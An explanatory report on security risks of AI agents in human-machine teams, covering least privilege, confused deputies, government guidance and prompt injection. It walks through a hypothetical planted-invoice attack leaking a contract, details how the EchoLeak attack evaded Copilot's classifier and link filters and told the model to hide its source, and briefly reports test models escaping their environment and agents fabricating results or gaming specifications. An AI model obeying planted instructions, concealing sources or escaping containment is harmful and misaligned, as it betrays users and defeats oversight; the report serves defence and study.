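# Security risks of agentic AI in human-machine teaming: how reliance on agents changes the attack surface

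## Agents, human-machine teams and attack surfaces

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses a series of actions towards a goal and carries them out using tools, with limited human supervision. A person asks for a result, such as a repaired program or a reconciled set of accounts, and the agent works out which files to open, which commands to run and whom to write to. Companies, armed forces and utilities now give agents work that employees or ordinary software used to do. They also give the agents passwords, access to records and sometimes the power to move money, so an attacker who can steer an agent can use all of these.

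"Agentic AI" has no single agreed definition. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, distinguish autonomy from agency, which the term tends to conflate. Autonomy is the power to act and decide independently. A system has more agency the better it adapts to reach complex goals, in complex surroundings, with little direct supervision. A scheduled backup has some autonomy because it runs with nobody present, but it has almost no agency because it does the same thing every night whatever it finds. Software like this, which follows steps its programmers fixed in advance, is conventional automation.

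People still set an agent's broad goals but delegate the pursuit of them. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change and which commands to run. These percentages are approximate because a model sorted the decisions. Security controls mostly govern decisions about how to do the work, such as who may open a file or run a command.

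A human-machine team consists of people and machines that share a task and depend on each other's work to complete it. The term is common in military writing. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes such teams as "interdependent" and argues that armed forces should treat the combination of human judgement and technology as central to success. An agent needs a person to set its goal and supply context, while the person needs the agent's output and often has not seen the material behind it. An attacker can therefore target the person, the agent, or whatever passes between them, such as a summary that the person trusts.

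An attack surface is all the points where an attacker can influence a system or take something from it, including login pages and employees who open attachments. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote the main government guidance on how agents change it, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Their basic point is that every component of an agent widens the attack surface.

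### A script and the agent that replaces it

Suppose a building-supplies company pays several hundred invoices a month, and a script has handled the routine ones for years. Suppliers upload invoices to a portal in a fixed format. At two each morning, the script looks up the purchase order for each new invoice and compares the amounts. If they match, it adds the payment to a file, using the account number from the company's own supplier list. The finance manager then releases the file to the bank. Invoices that don't match go into a queue for a clerk.

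The expensive part is the queue, which fills with scanned invoices, bills for partial deliveries, and claims for discounts promised in a contract. So the company replaces the script with an agent that reads the accounts mailbox, opens attachments in any format, finds the contract, checks the price against it, writes to the supplier if something looks wrong, and prepares the payment. The agent clears most of the old queue, but it also reads text from anyone who knows the company's email address.

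### The parts of an agent

The agencies describe an agent as a language model with tools, data sources, memory and a planning process, acting under privileges the organisation grants it.

The model produces text in response to text. On its own it cannot open a mailbox or pay anyone. It can only write out a request, such as "fetch the contract with this supplier", and ordinary software around it carries the request out. That exchange, repeated, is the planning loop. For one invoice it goes roughly like this:

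1. The surrounding software assembles a block of text: the company's standing instructions, the task, and the supplier's email.
2. The model responds with a request to fetch the contract.
3. The software fetches it, using the agent's login, and adds the contract to the block of text.
4. The model processes the longer text and requests the next action, perhaps an email to the supplier or a draft payment.
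5. The loop continues until the model reports that the invoice is done.

The model chose to put the contract before the email. No programmer specified that order, and the model might choose a different one next time. The company's instructions and the supplier's words also reach the model in the same block of text, which greatly affects what an attacker can do.

Tools are the actions the agent can take, such as searching the mailbox, querying the contract store or drafting a payment. Information passes both ways between the model and its tools, and the agencies warn that a tool can send instructions back to the model. They also note that models more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and that an attacker can publish a malicious tool under a name close to that of a legitimate one. A script calls only the components its programmer named, but an agent that can look for new tools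 is not limited to a fixed list unless somebody imposes one.

Data sources are whatever the agent consults, in this example the mailbox, the attachments and the contract store. Much of this is untrusted content, meaning anything the agent reads that someone other than its user or operator could have written. Supplier emails are untrusted, and so is the contract store if suppliers can comment on drafts in it.

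Memory lets the agent carry notes from one task to the next. After an exchange in March, it might record that a supplier has changed banks. If the exchange was fraudulent, the false note is still there in June, possibly with no record of its source.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to other systems that an agent may act, and they largely determine how much damage a hijacked agent can do. The agencies describe a hypothetical case similar to that of the invoice agent. For convenience, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's access, so they can alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the attacker acts under the agent's trusted identity.

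### How the two compare

The table sets the script beside the agent, assuming the company has added no special protections to either.

| | Invoice script | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who fixes the steps | Programmers, in advance | The model, during the task |
| What can act as an instruction | The program's code and settings | The company's instructions, and potentially any text the agent reads |
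| Breadth of access | One upload folder, the order and supplier lists, one payment file | Mailbox, contract store, outgoing email, payment system |
| Repeatability | The same input gives the same result | The same input can lead to different actions |
| Memory between tasks | None, beyond records its programmers specified | Notes that the agent writes and later relies on |
| How a fault is repaired | A programmer corrects the faulty line and tests it | The operator rewrites instructions, narrows access or changes the model, then tests many times over |
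| How much a person sees | A short log with entries of known meaning | Long logs, and usually a summary that the agent wrote |

Poor repeatability makes everything else in the table harder to manage. According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, identical prompts can produce different actions because of randomness in the model's output, differences in the surrounding text, and changes in the environment. Unlike the script, which will always reject a forged invoice it has rejected before, an agent may still pay one after rejecting it in fifty tests, so a tester can only estimate how often it fails. Logs offer limited help because the agencies describe them as bulky, repetitive and loosely structured, and add that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

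Scripts also carry risks. A script with too many database rights is just as useful to an intruder, and a bug in it repeats on every run. The clerk was exposed too, since fraudsters were sending finance staff false notices of changed bank details long before agents existed. The inputs that can reach the agent are more like the clerk's than the script's, but it works at closer to the script's speed. The agencies suggest that organisations with repetitive work consider alternatives before choosing an agent, including dropping tasks of little value.

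### Approving, watching and being absent

A person can supervise an agent by approving each action before the agent carries it out, usually by answering yes or no to a permission prompt that describes the action. The person can also let the agent act without asking, watch it work, and step in when something looks wrong. In other cases, the person is absent and at most checks the results later.

In the invoice example, approval means the clerk sees every outgoing email and draft payment before it goes out. Watching means the clerk has a live list of the agent's actions and a button to stop the agent. If the clerk is absent, the agent works through the night and leaves a report for the morning. This last arrangement depends on being able to undo mistakes, and a bank transfer to a thief is hard to undo.

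Most real deployments mix these. The company might let the agent read anything without asking, watch it during office hours, and require approval for payments. The agencies recommend a similar mix of monitoring during the task, mandatory approval for actions where an error would have serious consequences, and auditing afterwards. They also want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

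Claude Code requires users to approve actions by default, but users turn to automatic approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring the agent, which seems fair, although interruption counts don't measure how closely users were watching the rest of the time.

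People supervise a smaller share of an agent's actions on harder tasks. Across the agents that Anthropic's customers build on its models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. This is partly because answering a prompt for every step is impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

### How far delegation has grown

Most delegated work is still brief. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasts around 45 seconds and has hardly changed, but the longest turns have grown. The longest one in a thousand lasted at least about 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled. Models can probably handle more than people give them. Anthropic cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, that Anthropic's Claude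 Opus 4.5 model could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Newer models have since gone well past that. METR's figure measures how difficult a task is for a human, not how long an agent runs, so it cannot be compared directly with the length of turns in Claude Code.

Anthropic counted about ten actions per prompt on average between October 2025 and April 2026, and sometimes over a hundred. Over the same months, the share of sessions spent on operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. This work tends to need wider access than writing code does. These figures exclude agents that run without a person in the conversation, which are the least supervised and which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity.

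Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* that staff had already built 100,000 agents on the Pentagon's internal AI platform earlier in the year. But according to Williams, in *Pentagon staff embracing vibe coding*, the agents handled only about 25,000 sessions a day, or one session per agent every four days on average, and the work was routine administration on unclassified networks. The models themselves may not stay limited to those networks, as a senior official told the conference Harper covered that the department would also put frontier models, the most capable ones available, on its secret and top-secret networks.

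Energy companies are also adopting agentic AI. In a survey of almost 400 energy and finance leaders, reported in WAM's *Powering Possible report* (2026), the share of organisations using integrated agentic workflows rose from 15% to 33% in a year. The survey's publishers included the Abu Dhabi oil company ADNOC and Microsoft, which sells such systems. However, a Deloitte survey points to a similar level of interest. T&D World's *Deloitte: Utilities Increasing AI, Geospatial Investments* reported that 38% of 60 US utilities were piloting or deploying agentic AI in April 2026. Neither figure separates agents that draft maintenance reports from those that can control grid equipment, although the security risk depends mostly on this difference.

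In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) compare the present to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually and leave people fewer chances to intervene in real time or reverse course. Official advice is well behind practice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, although they observe in the same document that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure.

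### Four views of where the new risk lies

People who work on agent security disagree about what is new. Some see the problem as badly managed privileges, which established security practice already covers. Such privileges can turn an agent into a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Others argue that agents have a weakness ordinary software lacks, because a model may follow an attacker's instructions in the text it reads (prompt injection). A third group sees the risk in people, who check a machine less once it has usually been right (automation complacency). Some concerns involve no attacker, since an agent pursuing a legitimate goal may overstep, for example by paying a disputed invoice to clear the queue.

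These four views lead to different defences, but all of them can be partly true of the same theft. The invoice agent might give itself access to the supplier list to finish a task faster. A week later, an instruction planted in an email could get it to change an account number, which it should never have been able to do, and the clerk might approve the payment without opening the invoice.

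## The view that established security practice covers agents

Security teams have spent decades controlling who may open a file, run a program or release a payment. On this view, agents need the same controls, applied more strictly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies wrote in their May 2026 guidance that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems". Agents run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and depend on other digital services, so they face many of the same threats as other systems. The agencies therefore want organisations to handle AI security within their existing frameworks rather than as a separate discipline.

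The best argument for this position is that a model can act only through ordinary software, using a login that somebody issued. If the invoice agent's login can't change a supplier's bank details, no email can make the agent change them. This holds whether a fraudster deceives the model or the model makes a mistake, so the security team can limit the damage without predicting the model's behaviour.

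Another argument is organisational, because the invoice agent handles email, contracts and payments, and a team responsible only for "AI" would control none of them. The agencies expect the line between AI risks and other security risks to fade as companies put AI into everyday processes. Fisher and Galluzzo, who work on digital identity at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), make a similar case in NIST's *Back to the Future*. Many of the problems they see in early agent deployments, such as shared passwords and keys that never expire, are ones that identity specialists have fought for decades.

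### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it among eight design principles for shared computers. The rule limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. In one of the paper's examples, an airline reservation clerk can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the clerk supplies, but can't print the full passenger list. If the police ask for the list, the request has to go to the right level of management.

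Several of their other ideas matter for agents. "Complete mediation" means checking every access to every object, and being suspicious of any system that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check. "Separation of privilege" means requiring two keys, held by different people or programs. A "principal" is the entity that receives an authorisation, and so is the unit of accountability.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) shows that least privilege doesn't solve everything, using an example from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler let users name a file to receive debugging output. Engineers later gave the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, but that directory also held the company's billing records. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for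 the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The compiler held one authority from Tymshare and another from the user, and it had no way to specify which it was using, so the billing records were lost without anyone breaking in. A narrower permission, covering only the statistics file, would have protected them. But Hardy points out that the statistics file needs protection too, since a user could name that file instead, and the compiler must be able to write to it. Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but it doesn't give the deputy a way to specify which authority it is using.

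Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file and receive a second ticket from the user for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file could not give the compiler a ticket for it.

For each invoice, the company could similarly issue the invoice agent a ticket to pay one known supplier, at its existing account, up to the value of one purchase order. A forged invoice could not then send money to a new account. But Tymshare's programmers knew which line of the compiler's code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could attach the right ticket to each. In an agent, the model chooses which ticket to use and when, and prompt injection can influence that choice.

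### The five groups of risk

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five groups, and established practice fits some of them much better than others.

This view fits privilege risks best. The agencies' examples include a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Excess access also spreads between agents. If agent A fully trusts agent B, whoever compromises B can affect A. Privilege risks also include stolen identities, where an attacker with an agent's secret key can act as that agent. Monitoring tools that look for departures from normal behaviour may not detect this.

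Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation assembles the system. In the agencies' scenario, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions and calls account-management functions that should need a fresh check each time. Weak barriers between agents then let the attacker reach billing and refunds. Saltzer and Schroeder had already warned about relying on stored authorisation checks in a 1975 paper.

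Established security practice fits behaviour risks less well. The agencies describe an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group. This is the same problem as Hardy's compiler, and tighter permissions would help. But behaviour risks also include agents that misread what people want, mislead them, or meet a target through a harmful shortcut (specification gaming). An agent can do all of these without exceeding its permissions. For such cases the agencies recommend adversarial testing and changes in how developers train the model, neither of which is ordinary access control.

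Structural risks arise from interactions among agents, tools and data sources. In one scenario, a small coordination flaw makes several agents keep replanning and passing vague subtasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Partial failures lead some agents to fabricate results, which others accept as true. One agent then picks a malicious or badly configured tool, whose output carries harmful instructions back into the system, and sensitive data leaks. Checking each component separately would probably miss this failure because no single bug causes it. The agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards in the interactions between people, software and equipment.

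Accountability risks concern whether an organisation can trace an error to its cause. Suppose separate agents handle planning, retrieval and execution for payment approvals, and each keeps only a partial log. If a payment is wrong, investigators may be unable to tell which component or design choice caused the error, making it hard for the organisation to assign responsibility or show that it complied with the rules.

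### From a minor tool to an approved payment

The agencies' procurement scenario, in which an attacker takes over a minor tool and ends up approving payments, best illustrates what established practice can do. The agencies' recommendations correspond closely to the stages of the attack, though the agencies don't draw this connection themselves.

| Stage | What happens | A control the agencies recommend |
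|---|---|---|
| Deployment | To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once | The minimum access for each task, with extra rights that expire when the task ends |
| Growing reliance | Other agents come to depend on the procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions | Separate roles, with strict controls wherever one agent hands work to another |
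| Break-in | An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow | An approved list of tools and versions, which the organisation verifies regularly |
| Misuse | The attacker inherits the agent's access and sends crafted requests that alter contracts and approve payments, with no alert | A new authorisation check for every request, and human approval for high-impact actions |
| Concealment | The logs show a trusted agent at work, which delays detection | Several independent monitors that compare the agent's reports with system logs |

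None of these controls requires a theory of how language models work. If the agent had been able to draft payments but not approve them, the attacker would have obtained only drafts, not money. Because the case is hypothetical, it can't show how often real attacks take this form.

The scenario also combines two attack routes that call for different defences. The compromised tool might hold a copy of the agent's credentials, which the attacker then uses directly. Giving the tool its own narrow credential would prevent this. Or the tool might return text that leads the model to request the payment itself. The agent is then using its own valid credential to do something it has permission to do, so a fresh authorisation check will approve it. The agencies call their scenario a confused deputy, which describes this second route. A limit on whom the agent can pay and how much, or a second approver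 who looks at the invoice, would still protect the company.

The logs fail for the same reason. They correctly record that the procurement agent approved the payment, but not whose words prompted it. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that computer systems could rely on detecting breaches instead of preventing them, partly because a clever intruder can erase the traces. The agencies address that danger by keeping agents in environments with no write access to logs and by holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. These precautions are sensible, but the attacker in the procurement scenario doesn't need to alter or delete the logs.

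### Where agents strain the principles

#### Open-ended tasks

The airline could define its clerk's access because it knew what the clerk's job involved. The building-supplies company bought its agent to handle invoices that don't follow a pattern. Nobody can list in advance which contracts or mailboxes those invoices will require, so it is much easier to grant access to all of them. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at deployment. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of information that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user may see the combined result.

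Granting access in small pieces as the need arises is a partial answer. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, a specification that supports more detailed and changeable permissions than older access tokens. But someone or something still has to decide whether each request is justified. If the model's own explanation is enough, least privilege amounts to trusting the model. If a person decides every time, the requests pile up, and Fisher and Galluzzo warn that people then learn to click "allow" without thinking. Fixed rules avoid both problems, but only for requests that somebody foresaw.

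Strict limits on an agent's access may not hold either. Fisher and Galluzzo note that an agent trying to finish its task might exploit a vulnerability or find forgotten credentials that give it more access. Least privilege therefore also depends on how well the organisation protects every other password and key within the agent's reach.

#### Old permissions and new actions

Developers often give an agent a long-lived key because that is the quickest way to get it working. The key doesn't prove who is using it, so anyone who finds a copy can use it. People leave copies in configuration files and logs. Agents make this old problem worse because their tasks change as they work. An agent given permission to check a price may read a supplier's email and start a payment within an hour, while the same key is still valid.

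This strain looks the easiest to repair. Developers can already issue tokens that expire quickly, work with only one service, and are tied to their holder, so that stealing a token isn't enough to use it. The agencies recommend a central service that checks identity and authorisation at every request, which applies the older principle of complete mediation. Software can make hundreds of these checks during a task without the fatigue a person would feel. The checks can confirm that the agent is allowed to take an action, but not that the action makes sense for this invoice.

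#### Borrowed identities

Many people give an agent their own password or run it on a laptop under their own account. If a payments clerk does this, the payment system records the clerk's actions and the agent's under the same identity. If the agent then makes a fraudulent payment, the clerk can truthfully deny making it, but the log doesn't show which of them did. The system lacks non-repudiation, which means that whoever took an action can't credibly deny it. This property is very important in payments and health records.

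The agencies want every agent to be a distinct principal with its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a trusted registry, and want systems to refuse any agent that isn't listed. NIST also wants each agent to have its own identifier, bound to the person or system that operates it. A company can impose this on its own agents, but a shop or bank has much less control over the agents its customers use, since it may not be able to tell a customer from an agent that has the customer's password. Fisher and Galluzzo say that work on consumer agents is at an early stage and that the secure method will also have to be the easy one. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "psychological acceptability" covers this as well, since it requires that people be able to use a protection correctly as a matter of routine.

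#### Chains of delegation

Agents can pass work to other agents and sometimes create new ones. Saltzer and Schroeder show why that complicates access control by asking whether a user named O'Hara could ever get access to a certain file. Checking his current permissions isn't enough, because he might be able to change the file's permissions or change who may change them. When an agent can create helpers during a task and give them some of its authority, the answer also depends on helpers and permissions that don't exist until the task is under way.

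The agencies would forbid agents to alter their own privileges. They would also forbid agents to delegate without approval unless each delegation has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that is meant to carry details of the original authorisation along the chain so that authority shrinks as agents pass it on. Such records could show that the clerk authorised agent A, and that A authorised agent B to read one contract.

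Booth and colleagues ask how an agent could log its intent as well as its actions, in a form that others can verify and nobody can tamper with. Cryptography can protect a log entry from later changes, but it can't show that the entry was accurate when written, because an agent's account of its reasons is more text from the same model. The agencies suggest looking for mismatches between what an agent states it will do and what it does. This would catch some false accounts, but not cases where the agent accurately states a mistaken plan and then follows it.

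### What the agencies concede

The agencies themselves make much of the case against relying on established practice alone. They acknowledge that governance designed for people does not always carry over to autonomous agents, and that the relevant standards and security tools are immature. They regard input controls, including filters for planted instructions, as a partial remedy. They also warn that weaknesses in current evaluation methods can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. An auditor can test whether the invoice agent's login can open the payroll, but has no comparable test for whether the agent will use its legitimate access well.

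Controls designed for people, such as two-person approval, can be weaker when agents apply them. The agencies suggest approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and add a human for high stakes. Saltzer and Schroeder valued requiring two keys because no single accident, deception or breach of trust would then be enough to cause a loss. This protection depends on the two keyholders failing independently. Two agents that run on the same model and read the same forged invoice may well make the same mistake, so a second agent's approval could add much less protection than a second clerk's.

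The agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks is harder to reconcile with this view, because the restriction would seem unnecessary if existing practice were sufficient. A defender could reply that good security practice has always included refusing a system whose risks nobody can assess, so the restriction is itself part of existing practice. That reply is reasonable, but it supports only the more modest claim that companies can use existing frameworks to decide whether to use an agent. The agencies currently advise against using one that can move money.

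Organisations that go ahead anyway have less certainty. The agencies clearly expect some to do so, since they also give advice on high-stakes actions. They tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise containment and the ability to reverse mistakes over efficiency. The view that established practice covers agents is therefore much stronger for limiting the harm an agent can do than for ensuring that it uses its remaining access properly.

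### Guidance since May 2026

On 24 July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended the controls from its May advice after models that OpenAI was testing gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. It added that AI-specific measures should complement established practice, not replace it. The models had escaped their test environment partly by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability in third-party software. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the case doesn't represent ordinary use, but it does show that limits on access depend on the soundness of the software that enforces them.

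NIST is still working out its detailed advice on agent identity. Its February concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). By mid-November the project was called *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, where SI stands for "super intelligence", the term it now uses for AI. It had released a summary of the comments it had received and was still soliciting more. NIST plans to finish with a practice guide that shows working examples built from commercial products.

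In a second effort, NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI. The concept paper, as quoted in Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), describes AI risks as "distinct from traditional software" but proposes to address them by adapting those controls. NIST has proposed separate versions for single-agent and multi-agent systems.

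The identity project will begin with agents inside an organisation, where the organisation has most control over them and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of this initial work. If a supplier to the building-supplies company starts using an agent to send its invoices, the project's first guidance won't cover how to identify that agent or manage its access.

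## The view that agents have a weakness ordinary software lacks

An invoice agent with only the permissions it needs could still send a confidential contract to a stranger if it followed instructions in an email. People who hold the second view attribute this risk to a weakness that ordinary software lacks. A language model cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the material it should only process.

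The best-known advocates of this view are the software developer Simon Willison, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks security risks. The security company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection". Willison popularised the name "prompt injection" that September, by analogy with SQL injection, a much older attack on databases, and has written about the problem since.

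In the earliest attacks, the attacker was the person typing. Someone might ask a translation program to ignore its task and print a rude sentence, which embarrassed the vendor but did little else. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recounts how, in 2023, Greshake and colleagues hid text in a web page, and a chatbot that read the page overrode its own rules. This technique, called indirect prompt injection, matters far more for agents because the attacker needs no access to the agent, only to something the agent will read.

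Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users try to get output from a model that its vendor forbids. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim. He complains that developers who confuse the two ignore injection because they don't much care whether users can get a napalm recipe from a chatbot.

### One sequence of tokens

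A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and generates its response by repeatedly predicting the next token. It receives the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's request, and the agent's tool results so far as one sequence. In the invoice agent's input, the company's rule about keeping contracts confidential might be a few hundred tokens away from a supplier's email.

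Developers add markers to show where each part of the input came from, and they train models to give the operator's text priority. But the markers are also tokens in the sequence. 8kSec, a security training company, points out that the parts never reach the model as cryptographically separate channels. A processor blocks an ordinary program from writing to memory it isn't allowed to change. A model has no such mechanism inside it, and a marker only makes some continuations more likely than others.

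Much of an agent's usefulness depends on acting on what it reads, so better labels would not remove this weakness. The invoice agent should comply when a contract requires payment within 30 days or a supplier asks the company to quote a new order number. It should not comply when the same supplier asks for a competitor's price list, even though that request may have the same grammar and come from the same address. The agent therefore has to judge which requests in untrusted content fit its task instead of ignoring them all, and an attacker can try to influence that judgement.

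### Why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't transfer

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. The company's old invoice portal might have a search box for supplier names and build its SQL command by pasting in whatever a visitor types. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL could then change the command and perhaps read the whole supplier list. This fault resembles prompt injection, because text that should have been data acts as an instruction.

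Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which work for every possible input. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot and sends the supplier's name separately. The database determines the command's structure before it processes the name, so it treats any SQL in the slot as a name that matches no supplier.

In December 2025 the NCSC published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, a technical director at the agency. It argues that security professionals draw the wrong lesson from the resemblance between the two attacks. Databases handle commands and values in separate processes, so a programmer can keep them apart, but in a model there is only ever the "next token". David C describes current defences as attempts to overlay the two categories on a technology that doesn't have them. OWASP also finds no clean equivalent to a parameterised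 query in its 2026 entry on prompt injection, according to the software vendor Respan.

David C thinks there is a "good chance" that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was, and OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* describes it as unclear whether fool-proof prevention exists. Neither organisation claims to have proved that a remedy is impossible, and a future design might keep instructions and data apart. They also don't claim that models always follow planted text. Models often don't follow it, but nobody can guarantee that they won't, and an attacker can keep trying.

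That is why Willison distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends twenty differently worded emails has about a 64% chance of getting at least one past the filter. Blocking known phrases is even weaker because attackers can rephrase a request in endless ways.

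David C prefers to describe a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers could repair Hardy's compiler by attaching the right authority to each operation. David C argues that nobody can repair a model this way, so designers should limit what a confused model can do. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may be a bad use for a language model.

He recommends a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes a party's text, the model's privileges drop to that party's. An invoice agent that has just opened a supplier's email could then do only what the supplier could do, such as submit an invoice or ask when payment is due. Least privilege sets an agent's access according to its job, but this rule also considers what the agent has read, so two agents with the same login and task would have different rights if only one had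 opened an outside attachment. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the invoice agent from comparing an emailed invoice with a confidential contract, which is much of what the company bought it to do.

### From a planted email to a leaked contract

Suppose a timber merchant wants to know the discounts that a competitor gives the building-supplies company. The company has given its agent access to the whole contract store and hasn't added any special protections. An indirect injection could work like this:

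1. The merchant emails a plausible invoice. Among the usual billing details, the attachment contains a passage that looks like a routine request about which documents to include in the reply.
2. The agent opens the attachment overnight. The surrounding software adds its text to the sequence that already holds the company's instructions and the task.
3. The model requests the competitor's contract. The agent's login can open any contract, so the software fetches it.
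4. The contract's text joins the sequence, and the model drafts a reply to the merchant that includes the discounts.
5. The email tool sends the reply.

The merchant hasn't stolen a password or installed malware, and the log contains only routine work, as in the agencies' procurement scenario. The clerk may read a morning summary that lists the invoice as settled and omits the contract. If the passage doesn't affect the model, the merchant can send another invoice next week with different wording.

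### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three properties that lets an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The merchant needed all three, so removing any one would have stopped the theft, though each removal would have had a different drawback for the company.

| Element | In the invoice agent | Effect of removing it | What the company loses |
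|---|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | The contract store and the mailbox | The model has no contract to disclose | The agent can't check prices |
| Exposure to untrusted content | Emails, attachments, suppliers' comments on draft contracts | The merchant's words never reach the model | The agent can't handle the irregular invoices it was bought for |
| External communication | Outgoing email, and anything else that contacts an outside server | The model may open the contract but can't deliver it | A clerk has to write to suppliers |

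The capability in the last row is often the easiest to give up. Willison lists fourteen products in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But there are more such routes than a company might expect. Stolen data can leave in the address of an image that a tool loads from an outside server, or in a link that the user clicks.

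Vendors also can't protect users from combinations of tools they assemble themselves. A person might connect one company's mail tool to another's file tool, neither of which is dangerous alone. Sometimes a single tool creates the same danger. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that could read public problem reports anyone can file, open private code, and publish proposed changes where an attacker could see them.

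The trifecta describes data theft, but agents can do other kinds of harm without meeting all three of its conditions. If the invoice agent can approve payments, a planted instruction might redirect one without disclosing any document, so blocking outgoing email wouldn't help. David C's broader test is to assume that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call and ask what the worst outcome would be.

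### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant in Microsoft's office software. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the employee's emails, files and chats, and adds what it finds to the text the model receives. Only employees can ask it questions, but anyone can send an employee an email. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, used this to build an attack they named EchoLeak.

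Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how the EchoLeak attack got past a series of safeguards. Microsoft used a classifier to screen incoming text for planted instructions. The researchers' email never mentioned AI and read like a request to the employee, so the classifier let it through. The email was also long and covered many common workplace subjects, which made Copilot likely to retrieve it when the employee asked about any of them.

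Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the model followed the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in view and write it into the address of an image. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. The employee's software then tried to load the image automatically, which would send the address to whoever ran the server. Another safeguard allowed images only from approved sites, but the researchers got round it by routing the request through an approved Microsoft service that would fetch outside pages. The email also told its reader not to mention it, so Copilot's answer didn't name it as a source.

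Copilot couldn't send emails, but the attack succeeded because loading an image was enough external communication. Aim Labs called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to click on anything. The employee did have to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email, but regular users would do that sooner or later. Ravia believes no setting available to a customer's administrators could have prevented the attack.

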